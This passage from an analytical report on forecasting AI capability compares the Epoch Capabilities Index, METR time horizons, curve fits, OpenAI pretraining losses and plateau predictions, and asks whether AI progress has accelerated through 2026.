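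The time horizon is measured in hours, a natural unit, but equal gains in hours needn't be equal gains in ability. METR estimated a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That gain of about 7 hours is larger than the entire gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same update added 5 points, about a fifth of the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Few people who used both models would describe the update as larger than all previous progress in AI, which is a good reason to count doublings instead of hours. Counting doublings is still a judgement about what "capability" should mean, and the measurements don't require it.

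The measured rise also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI scores mathematics and software engineering separately, on scales comparable with the general index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a mathematics record of 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, 3 points below Claude Fable 5.1. An index made up mostly of programming tests would have shown no new record that day.

A higher score also doesn't show which jobs a model can now do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. A model can gain 5 points and still fall short of the standard an employer needs, and a later gain of 1 point might be enough to meet it.

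### An attempt to date milestones

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast when AI would reach particular capability milestones by relating capability to training compute and estimating when enough compute would be available. Costa collected public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, but found that the evidence could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The paper became an audit of that evidence.

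Too few systems had figures for both training compute and METR's time horizon. Compute was available for 43 of the 62 and a horizon for 26, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) had a compute figure and none had a horizon. Most closed systems had a horizon but no compute figure, and compute was missing for every closed release from 2026 in the sample. A forecaster would have to assume that the relationship seen in seven mostly older systems still held for the newest ones. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less compute than outsiders had estimated, which suggests that this assumption could be badly wrong.

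Changes to the tests also make progress harder to measure. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon measure with version 1.1, and seven systems in Costa's sample had results on both. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of six months on version 1.0 would therefore become about five months on version 1.1, with no change in the AI. Anyone who joined old results to new ones without adjusting could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

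For another pair of tests, the result depended on the scale used to measure gains. Six systems had taken both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logistic scale, gains on the two tests were almost equal, with a slope of 0.98. The slope was 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. With so few systems, Costa's comparisons could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would require running roughly 23 to 31 systems on both versions of a test.

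The evidence was also less independent than it looked, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time horizon programme, and a flaw in METR's tasks could affect most of the results at once. That share partly reflects how Costa built the sample, choosing systems to suit the planned comparison of compute with capability. Including METR's horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems would give 52 results. The audit is good evidence that this forecast lacked data, but weaker evidence about the field's measurements in general.

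Costa notes that a forecast based on release dates can be useful even when compute figures are missing. The steady-progress model is based on release dates, so the shortage of compute data does it little harm, but changing tests and shared errors remain a problem. Costa recommends that forecasters name the exact version of the test, explain how they linked it to earlier versions, and check their method against results they did not use to build it.

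### What can still be forecast

Stretching a scale can change the size of every step between models, but it doesn't change their order. A forecast that the best model in December will beat the best model in June means the same thing whether capability is measured on the ECI, in hours or in doublings. Forecasting which company will lead doesn't require a scale with equal units either, but it does require tests broad enough that the leader doesn't depend on the mix of mathematics and programming.

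Short-term forecasts of how much capability will rise also hold up well, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose capability rises by 14 ECI points a year, and the time horizon doubles every 5 points. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that the horizon grew by a constant number of hours would predict a 28% increase over the next 53 days, when the true increase would be 33%. That error is much smaller than the usual uncertainty about a single model. For a year ahead, the same forecaster would predict a horizon 2.9 times as long, when it would actually be 7 times as long.

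Epoch AI fitted its trend line to models up to Claude Fable 5, so the records set since June 2026 are a small test of the line on new data. The line reached about 165 at the start of September, close to the scores that followed from Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-6 Astra (166). For Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the line predicted 168, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. The model scored 174, at the very top of that interval.

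Part of the last miss arose because Epoch AI had meanwhile recalculated Astra's score, raising it from 166 to 169. If Fable 5.2's score is lowered by the same 3 points, it is about 3 points above the line, which is high but not extraordinary. Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point".

Converting a forecast for several years ahead from one capability scale to another adds a great deal of uncertainty. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their capability scores to October 2028 and predicted a rise about three times as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Converted into a time horizon, the forecast was 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

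## Has the rate of progress stayed constant?

AI capability has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before, on both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. From September 2024 to June 2026, the rate on the index hardly changed. Some evidence suggests another speed-up since late 2025, but most of that evidence comes from inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Testing eight curves

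A curve with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any past record, so a close fit is weak evidence of the shape of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares eight curves by how well they predict later scores. In the table, y is capability, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers Epoch AI estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
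|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each kind of model |
| Line with at most one break | y = a + bt, where b may change once | Constant before and after the break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
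| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, a method that imitates real forecasting. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added the next release, fitted the curves again, made new predictions, and carried on in this way through the rest of the data. Each curve's score was its root mean square error:

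RMSE = √(average of (predicted score − actual score)²)

Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on releases within six months of each forecast.

A rough example shows how a straight-line forecast can fail. The line through GPT-4 (126.2 in March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0 in June 2024) rises 3 points a year. Extending it gives a best score of 131.5 in December 2024, but o1 scored 142.7 that month, 11 points higher.

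The reasoning split gave the best predictions on three of Epoch AI's four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests. Reasoning models started from a higher level than non-reasoning models and improved two to three times as fast.

More frequent releases do not explain this result. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which joined successive records with straight lines so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held with all four methods.

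The reasoning split's lead over the other curves was less secure. Epoch AI dropped observations one at a time and checked whether another curve then performed best. On individual measures, several upward-bending curves did about as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. A single straight line predicted the index best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like the test's, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could have gone undetected.

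Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that show faster progress mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Tasks that are harder to check may not have improved at the same pace. WeirdML, which showed no clear speed-up, is also a programming test, so the speed-up may not extend to every kind of coding.

The comparison does not show that reasoning training caused the acceleration. Within the same few months, developers also expanded RL and let models compute for longer on each question. Separating reasoning models from the rest describes the acceleration well, but a forecaster in August 2024 could not have used that split to predict it, because the first reasoning models came out in September.

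### From 6 points a year to 14

Using data from later in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier rose 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among non-reasoning models. The two kinds of model overlapped in time, since developers were still setting non-reasoning records in February 2025. The table uses the same scores to show how fast the overall frontier rose in three successive periods.

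| From | To | Days | Rise in ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1-mini (September 2024) | 548 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 329 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 306 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The rate doubled after the first period and then stayed the same. If it had kept climbing as it did between the first two periods, it would have reached about 20 points a year in the third. Errors in the scores make the difference between the last two rates uncertain by roughly 3 points, so the rate could have risen slightly in the third period, but probably not to 20 points a year.

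Progress in the first period was very uneven. The record barely rose in the year after GPT-4, while o1-mini raised it by 6.6 points in a day.

The average for non-reasoning models is similarly misleading because it includes the year that GPT-4's rivals took to catch up. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 a year later, the best non-reasoning score rose 11 points, nearly twice the average of 6 and not far below the rate for reasoning models. A trend line starting in 2024 instead of 2023 would show that non-reasoning models were also improving quickly.

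An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration in ECI progress to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-mini. The growth rate of METR's time horizon also rose in October 2024, by a smaller 40%. Reasoning models probably account for part of the speed-up, but it seems to have begun before anyone released one.

### The time horizon

METR's original study, released in March 2025, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

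Much of this change had already happened by the middle of 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published that August, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought heavy spending on RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but found that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jumps.

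In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 and calculated the doubling time again:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so both figures in the first row use those models' old results. With either set of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, which would not happen if growth had been constant since 2019.

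But the estimated rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth, without any change in the AI. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions were 35% and 57% shorter on the new tasks, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, which made the trend line steeper. METR's 95% intervals for the doubling time, 129 to 211 days on the old tasks and 107 to 161 days on the new ones, overlap considerably.

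The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a longer doubling time than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The two estimates come from different tasks and periods, so they do not show that progress slowed, but they give no sign that growth in the time horizon accelerated again in 2026. The ECI implies a similar rate, since a gain of 14 points a year, at 5 points per doubling, implies a doubling every 130 days.

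Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so underlying ability may have progressed differently from the time horizon. Models passed through that range in the two years between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 with a horizon of an hour. Doublings in that period were therefore comparatively easy. If the horizon has grown at a similar rate since then, ability has probably been rising faster than before.

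### How reliable is the doubling time?

METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, but some tasks have only a few successful human attempts. For others, METR had to estimate the time because nobody succeeded or nobody tried. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time still changed by less than 10%.

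The reason is that a doubling time depends on the ratio between early and late horizons. Suppose every recorded time is too short by the same factor k. The corrected horizon is then

k · H₀ · 2^(t/d)

which is longer at every date but has the same doubling time d.

An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who would have finished them unusually fast. Suppose the recorded times are right for 15-minute tasks, but an ordinary professional would need 32 hours for a task recorded as taking 16. Models that went from the 15-minute tasks to this one would have made seven doublings rather than six over the same period, so the true doubling time would be 3.1 months rather than 3.6.

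The horizons of the newest models are the least certain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the January tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them. In March, METR (2026) reported that this had made results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had affected older models less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, or roughly five weeks of progress at the current rate. That would be a large error in a forecast for next month but a small one in a trend over several years.

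### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published pretraining losses for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. Pachocki argues that most AI methods use intelligence gained by learning to predict a very large body of data, so better prediction is the key to understanding progress.

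GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Since the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

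Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses. Until February 2026 the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and after that by 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model that appears in the published data.

The speed-up is surprising because standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown, with each tenfold increase in compute lowering the loss by less than the one before. OpenAI must have found better training methods or data, increased its training runs much faster than before, or both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations.

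The sevenfold ratio relies on a baseline of 0.022 a year, which averages one fast year with nearly three slow ones. The loss fell by 0.08 in about a year at most, between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from an improvement with the larger GPT-4.5. It began falling quickly with GPT-5.3. Compared with the fast year alone, the decline in 2026 is at most about twice as fast.

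GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may explain some of the flat stretch. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published losses do not correct for this change. If each new token covered 5% more text, for example, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss about 5% higher. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to 0.86 with the old tokenizer, a clear improvement on GPT-4.

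The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the whole graph may be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The 13 results may also come from fewer than 13 separate pretraining runs, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses. The fast period covers only about nine months at one company.

Even if the break is real, it is in pretraining rather than overall capability. Pretraining loss does not capture the benefit of reasoning before answering, so GPT-4o and o3 could have similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica notes. In 2026, pretraining progress seems to have sped up without a similar speedup in overall capability. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell several times faster than before, while its best ECI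 score rose at about 15 points a year, close to the earlier trend.

Better pretraining may take time to improve released models, because developers still have to work out how best to train the new base model with RL. It may also have replaced gains from RL that were getting harder to find. We can't distinguish these possibilities using the losses, which also don't measure how fast RL was improving over the same period.

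### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of whether progress at one company has sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

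The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. It offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do, which could make its scores the better guide to real capability.

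Released models alone give weaker evidence that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at them could see a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, and no lasting change in the rate. The unreleased models rule out that explanation, because their scores kept rising faster after the jump.

A jump may still account for part of the increase. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, and this also fitted the data well. The graph has too few models to show whether this fits better than a single change to 1.9 times the old rate. In both versions, Anthropic is improving faster than it did before late 2025.

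METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR thought other factors probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the rate of AI progress would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten because faster progress uses up the easiest improvements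 sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

METR found no evident bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders largely cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR also noted that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

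Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was not exaggerating. In August it publicly said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also went further than Anthropic's public position, considering it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

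### One line, several segments or a curve?

Straight segments with a break in 2024 are the best simple description of progress on public capability measures. A single straight line missed the large rise in the ECI after 2023, and it does not fit a horizon whose doubling time depends on the starting date. The break was probably not a single clean event, since estimates of its date range from April to October and o1-mini brought a jump as well as a faster rate.

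Continuous acceleration remains possible, particularly for the time horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's January data and found that they matched the past about equally well but led to very different predictions. The ECI provides somewhat stronger evidence against continuous acceleration, because it rose at almost the same rate in both halves of the period from September 2024 to June 2026. Continuous acceleration could still have produced this result if measurement errors happened to hide it.

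The rate of progress may have changed a second time in late 2025 or early 2026. Anthropic's internal scores and OpenAI's losses, which measure different things, changed direction within about four months of each other. But the public frontier did not speed up immediately. If its rate had doubled in October 2025, the trend line would have reached about 171 by 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the record that day at 162.5, almost exactly on the old line. Claude Fable 5.2 was well above that line in November, but one model is not enough to establish a new rate.

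A faster rate also might not hold steady. Cotra argues that improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain a doubled pace. Progress would speed up again if that help grew faster than needed, and slow down if it grew more slowly. The trend would form a new straight segment only if the growing help from AI roughly offset the growing difficulty, as growth in staff and compute did in earlier years.

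All of these measurements favour tasks that computers can check. The slower growth that Naam found in OpenAI's own work suggests that a change in the rate of progress on benchmarks may not mean an equal change in useful work.

For a forecast of public releases made in December 2026, the best-supported starting point is the rate since September 2024, 14 ECI points a year. Applying METR's 1.4-fold figure for all developers would raise it to about 20. After three months, forecasts based on the two rates would differ by 1.4 points, less than the usual error in a single model's score. After a year, they would differ by almost 6 points, or slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon.

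## How well do plateau models fit the record?

Forecasters have predicted several times since late 2024 that AI progress was about to level off, but so far it has not done so on any date they gave. One idea behind these forecasts, that steady progress may depend on a supply of new methods, has held up better.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from around the start of 2025, describes a slow scenario in which a recent flurry of articles suggesting that AI had "hit a wall" were right about pretraining. In this scenario, good text gets harder to find and larger models get harder to justify, so the next generation improves less than GPT-4 did. Reasoning models keep improving, but mostly on self-contained tasks with clear answers, and tasks that take people more than a few hours are especially difficult. Further progress requires a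 breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, which happens only every few years. The post presents this as the slowest path its author could argue for, short of a catastrophe or a deliberate pause.

GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the articles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it "our largest and best model for chat yet" and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* took its high price as a sign that the model was very big. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released in December 2024.

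But o1 reasons at length before answering, and GPT-4.5 does not. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4, which also answers without that reasoning. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the team that built the model, explains that OpenAI used each whole version number for a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a version is a tenfold increase (10 × 10 = 100). TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) describes an analysis in which GPT-4.5's benchmark results fell roughly where a log-linear scaling curve predicted. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. That is a good reason to expect developers to look for improvements that need less compute, but scores on the curve keep rising with compute rather than reaching a plateau.

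A stronger pretrained model can also make later training more effective. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes how OpenAI makes reasoning models by training existing base models further, and *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open-source projects that RL works much better on models with more pretraining. People who thought pretraining was advancing slowly in early 2025 were right, but any who expected that to last were wrong, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026. Raschka, who repeatedly said in 2025 that pretraining was "boring" rather than plateauing, took the new figures as confirmation.

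OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described the model as "a significant leap in intelligence", but the measured gains were smaller. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous best, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At an 80% success rate, the horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 25. One reply called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that required a horizon of about four hours at 80% success by the end of the year.

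That was a fair argument against acceleration, but it did not show that progress was stalling. GPT-5 beat the previous record on Epoch AI's index by 2.5 points, slightly more than the 2.2 that steady progress would have added since then. Less than four months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon AXRP gives as 4 hours 50 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's.

### A sigmoid through METR's data

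The most developed statistical case for a plateau comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026. METR had argued that an S-curve fitted to its time horizons would not begin to flatten until far in the future. The preprint fits one to the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

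h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling, while δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the timing. The curve gains the most minutes per month at its inflection point, and its gains shrink after that. Ge and colleagues put the inflection at 6 June 2025, which was already eight months in the past.

They also propose a model with two parts, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

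h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The base part b and the reasoning part r are both sigmoids, and r applies only to reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. In this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth until they became prohibitively expensive, and reasoning drove it afterward. The base part has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026.

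Taking the square root of each published mean squared error gives a typical error for each curve, in minutes:

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 54 |

The single sigmoid's lead is less impressive than it looks because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimize this error, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Errors in minutes come mostly from the newest models. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 0.4 minutes instead of 4 is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 13 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% miss on GPT-5 adds 188.

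The model with two exponentials, in the last row, turns into METR's curve when γ₂ is zero, so it should be able to fit about as well. Yet its typical error is three times as large. The fitting method probably affected the ranking as much as the curves' shapes did, since Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks rather than to horizons.

They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they judged each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. They describe a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, and say they did not set out to make a rigorous forecast. Their version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

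### Why a product of sigmoids can look exponential

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about technologies that multiply one another's effects, where each follows a sigmoid and the midpoints are evenly spaced in time. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add. A sigmoid grows at a nearly constant percentage rate well before its midpoint and hardly at all well after it, so the growth rate of their combined effect is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet matured.

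With five technologies, the growth rate starts at five units, drops to four after the first midpoint, then to three, and so on. After the last midpoint, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. A short stretch of the curve looks exponential, even though the growth rate is falling in steps.

This theorem fits METR's record poorly. It assumes a fixed set of technologies, so growth can only slow down, but METR's data show growth speeding up, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to about four. For growth to hold steady or speed up, new technologies have to arrive as old ones mature. Suppose each new method raises the time horizon tenfold over a year and then gives nothing more. If a new method starts every year, the horizon grows tenfold a year and the curve looks fairly smooth. If one year brings no new method, growth stops once the previous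 method has delivered its gain.

### Testing the ceiling

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the single sigmoid is 6 June 2025. METR's figures for o3 (April 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025) suggest a horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes on that date, so the curve's ceiling is about 3.4 hours. If the horizon on that date were 20 minutes longer, the ceiling would still be only 4.1 hours.

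METR had already measured a model above that level. It added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, to its time horizon page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, according to the page's update log. The predicted decline in monthly gains did not happen either. The horizon rose 45 minutes in just under four months from o3 to GPT-5, then 153 minutes in about the same time from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5.

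On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date of the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR had switched to a new set of tasks by then, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old ones. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, so this result alone does not completely rule the ceiling out. But in November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, five times the adjusted ceiling, on still harder tasks.

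Errors in the human completion times don't explain the forecast's failure, because the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would shift the ceiling and the later measurements together.

The two-part model predicts a later plateau, and its ceiling is harder to work out. Ge and colleagues report that its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. An exponential that starts at one hour in February 2025 and doubles every seven months reaches about five hours by then. The reasoning sigmoid would have just passed its midpoint, so it could at most double. If the base part had nearly levelled off, as it does in the model, the ceiling would be no more than about 10 hours, or 15 after adjusting for the new tasks. METR measured 27 hours in November, well above both figures.

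A different scale would not have changed this result. Whether progress is slowing can depend on whether we count hours or doublings, but if models stop improving, the curve is flat on every scale.

### Does steady progress need new methods?

Both dates proved wrong, but Ge and colleagues also argue more generally that anyone who extends METR's trend is in effect predicting that developers will keep finding breakthroughs. The move from GPT-4o to o3 supports this, since OpenAI made that gain through large-scale RL, with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. If developers had not found that method, a forecaster who extended the trend in 2024 would probably have been too optimistic.

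The pretraining record is harder to reconcile with their model. The base part was supposed to be past its inflection point in November 2024, yet OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than in 2025. A single sigmoid cannot speed up again after its midpoint. A defender could count better pretraining methods as a new technology with its own curve. But if every unexpected gain counts as a new technology, no result could contradict the model, and it could not predict when the plateau would come.

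To forecast with this idea, we need to know how often new methods arrive and how much progress depends on each. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* counts one major breakthrough, RL on chains of reasoning, in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. It suggests that AI could replace people in nearly all economic activity within three or four years only if there were at least one breakthrough of that size every year.

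Suppose major methods arrive at random, one every two years on average, and each sustains progress for two years. The chance that no new method arrives before the current one runs out is e⁻¹, or 37%, so a plateau would be likely within a few years. If progress instead comes from ten smaller lines of research, each with an independent 37% chance of stalling, the expected slowdown is about a third. The chance that all ten stall together is about one in 20,000.

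Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's algorithmic gains to small improvements, which is closer to the second picture, while reasoning models are closer to the first. Developers publish too little about how they trained their 2026 models for outsiders to tell which picture describes recent progress better.

### Did the speed-up fade?

A milder forecast was that progress would slow without stopping. The early 2026 analysis of METR's data discussed above in connection with the supply of RL tasks described the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 as a temporary effect of expanding RL. It predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026 and that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2027.

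Under this forecast, progress slows after the fast period, but models keep the gain. Two years of doubling every three and a half months gives almost seven doublings, while the older trend would give about three and a half. Models' horizons would end up about ten times as long as under the older trend, a gain equivalent to roughly two extra years of progress at the old rate.

There was some sign of a slowdown in August 2025. The time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from 20 minutes for o3 to 25 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a doubling time of almost a year. But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the horizon at a 50% success rate grew much faster over the same period.

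The 2026 results mostly go against the forecast. The later stages of training did come to use about as much compute as pretraining, but the doubling time was still 3.6 months in November, and METR found faster progress at Anthropic after October 2025.

A modest slowdown is still possible. On METR's January tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The best model would have reached about 17 hours by early November 2026 if the doubling time had returned to seven months right after that release, and about 52 hours if it had stayed at three and a half months. METR's highest figure, 27 hours, implies a doubling time of about five months. This calculation combines results from two different sets of tasks, so METR's own estimate is better evidence. But errors in individual horizon estimates can exceed a whole doubling, so a small change could easily go undetected.

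RL may also have slowed while faster pretraining made up for it. In that case the forecasters were right about RL but wrong about overall capability. The prediction for 2027 remains untested.

### The predictions in *A Bear Case*

Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) is a more pessimistic forecast, posted on LessWrong a week after GPT-4.5's release. It predicts that existing methods will keep producing better scores but will not lead to AGI. Several of its predictions are specific enough to check.

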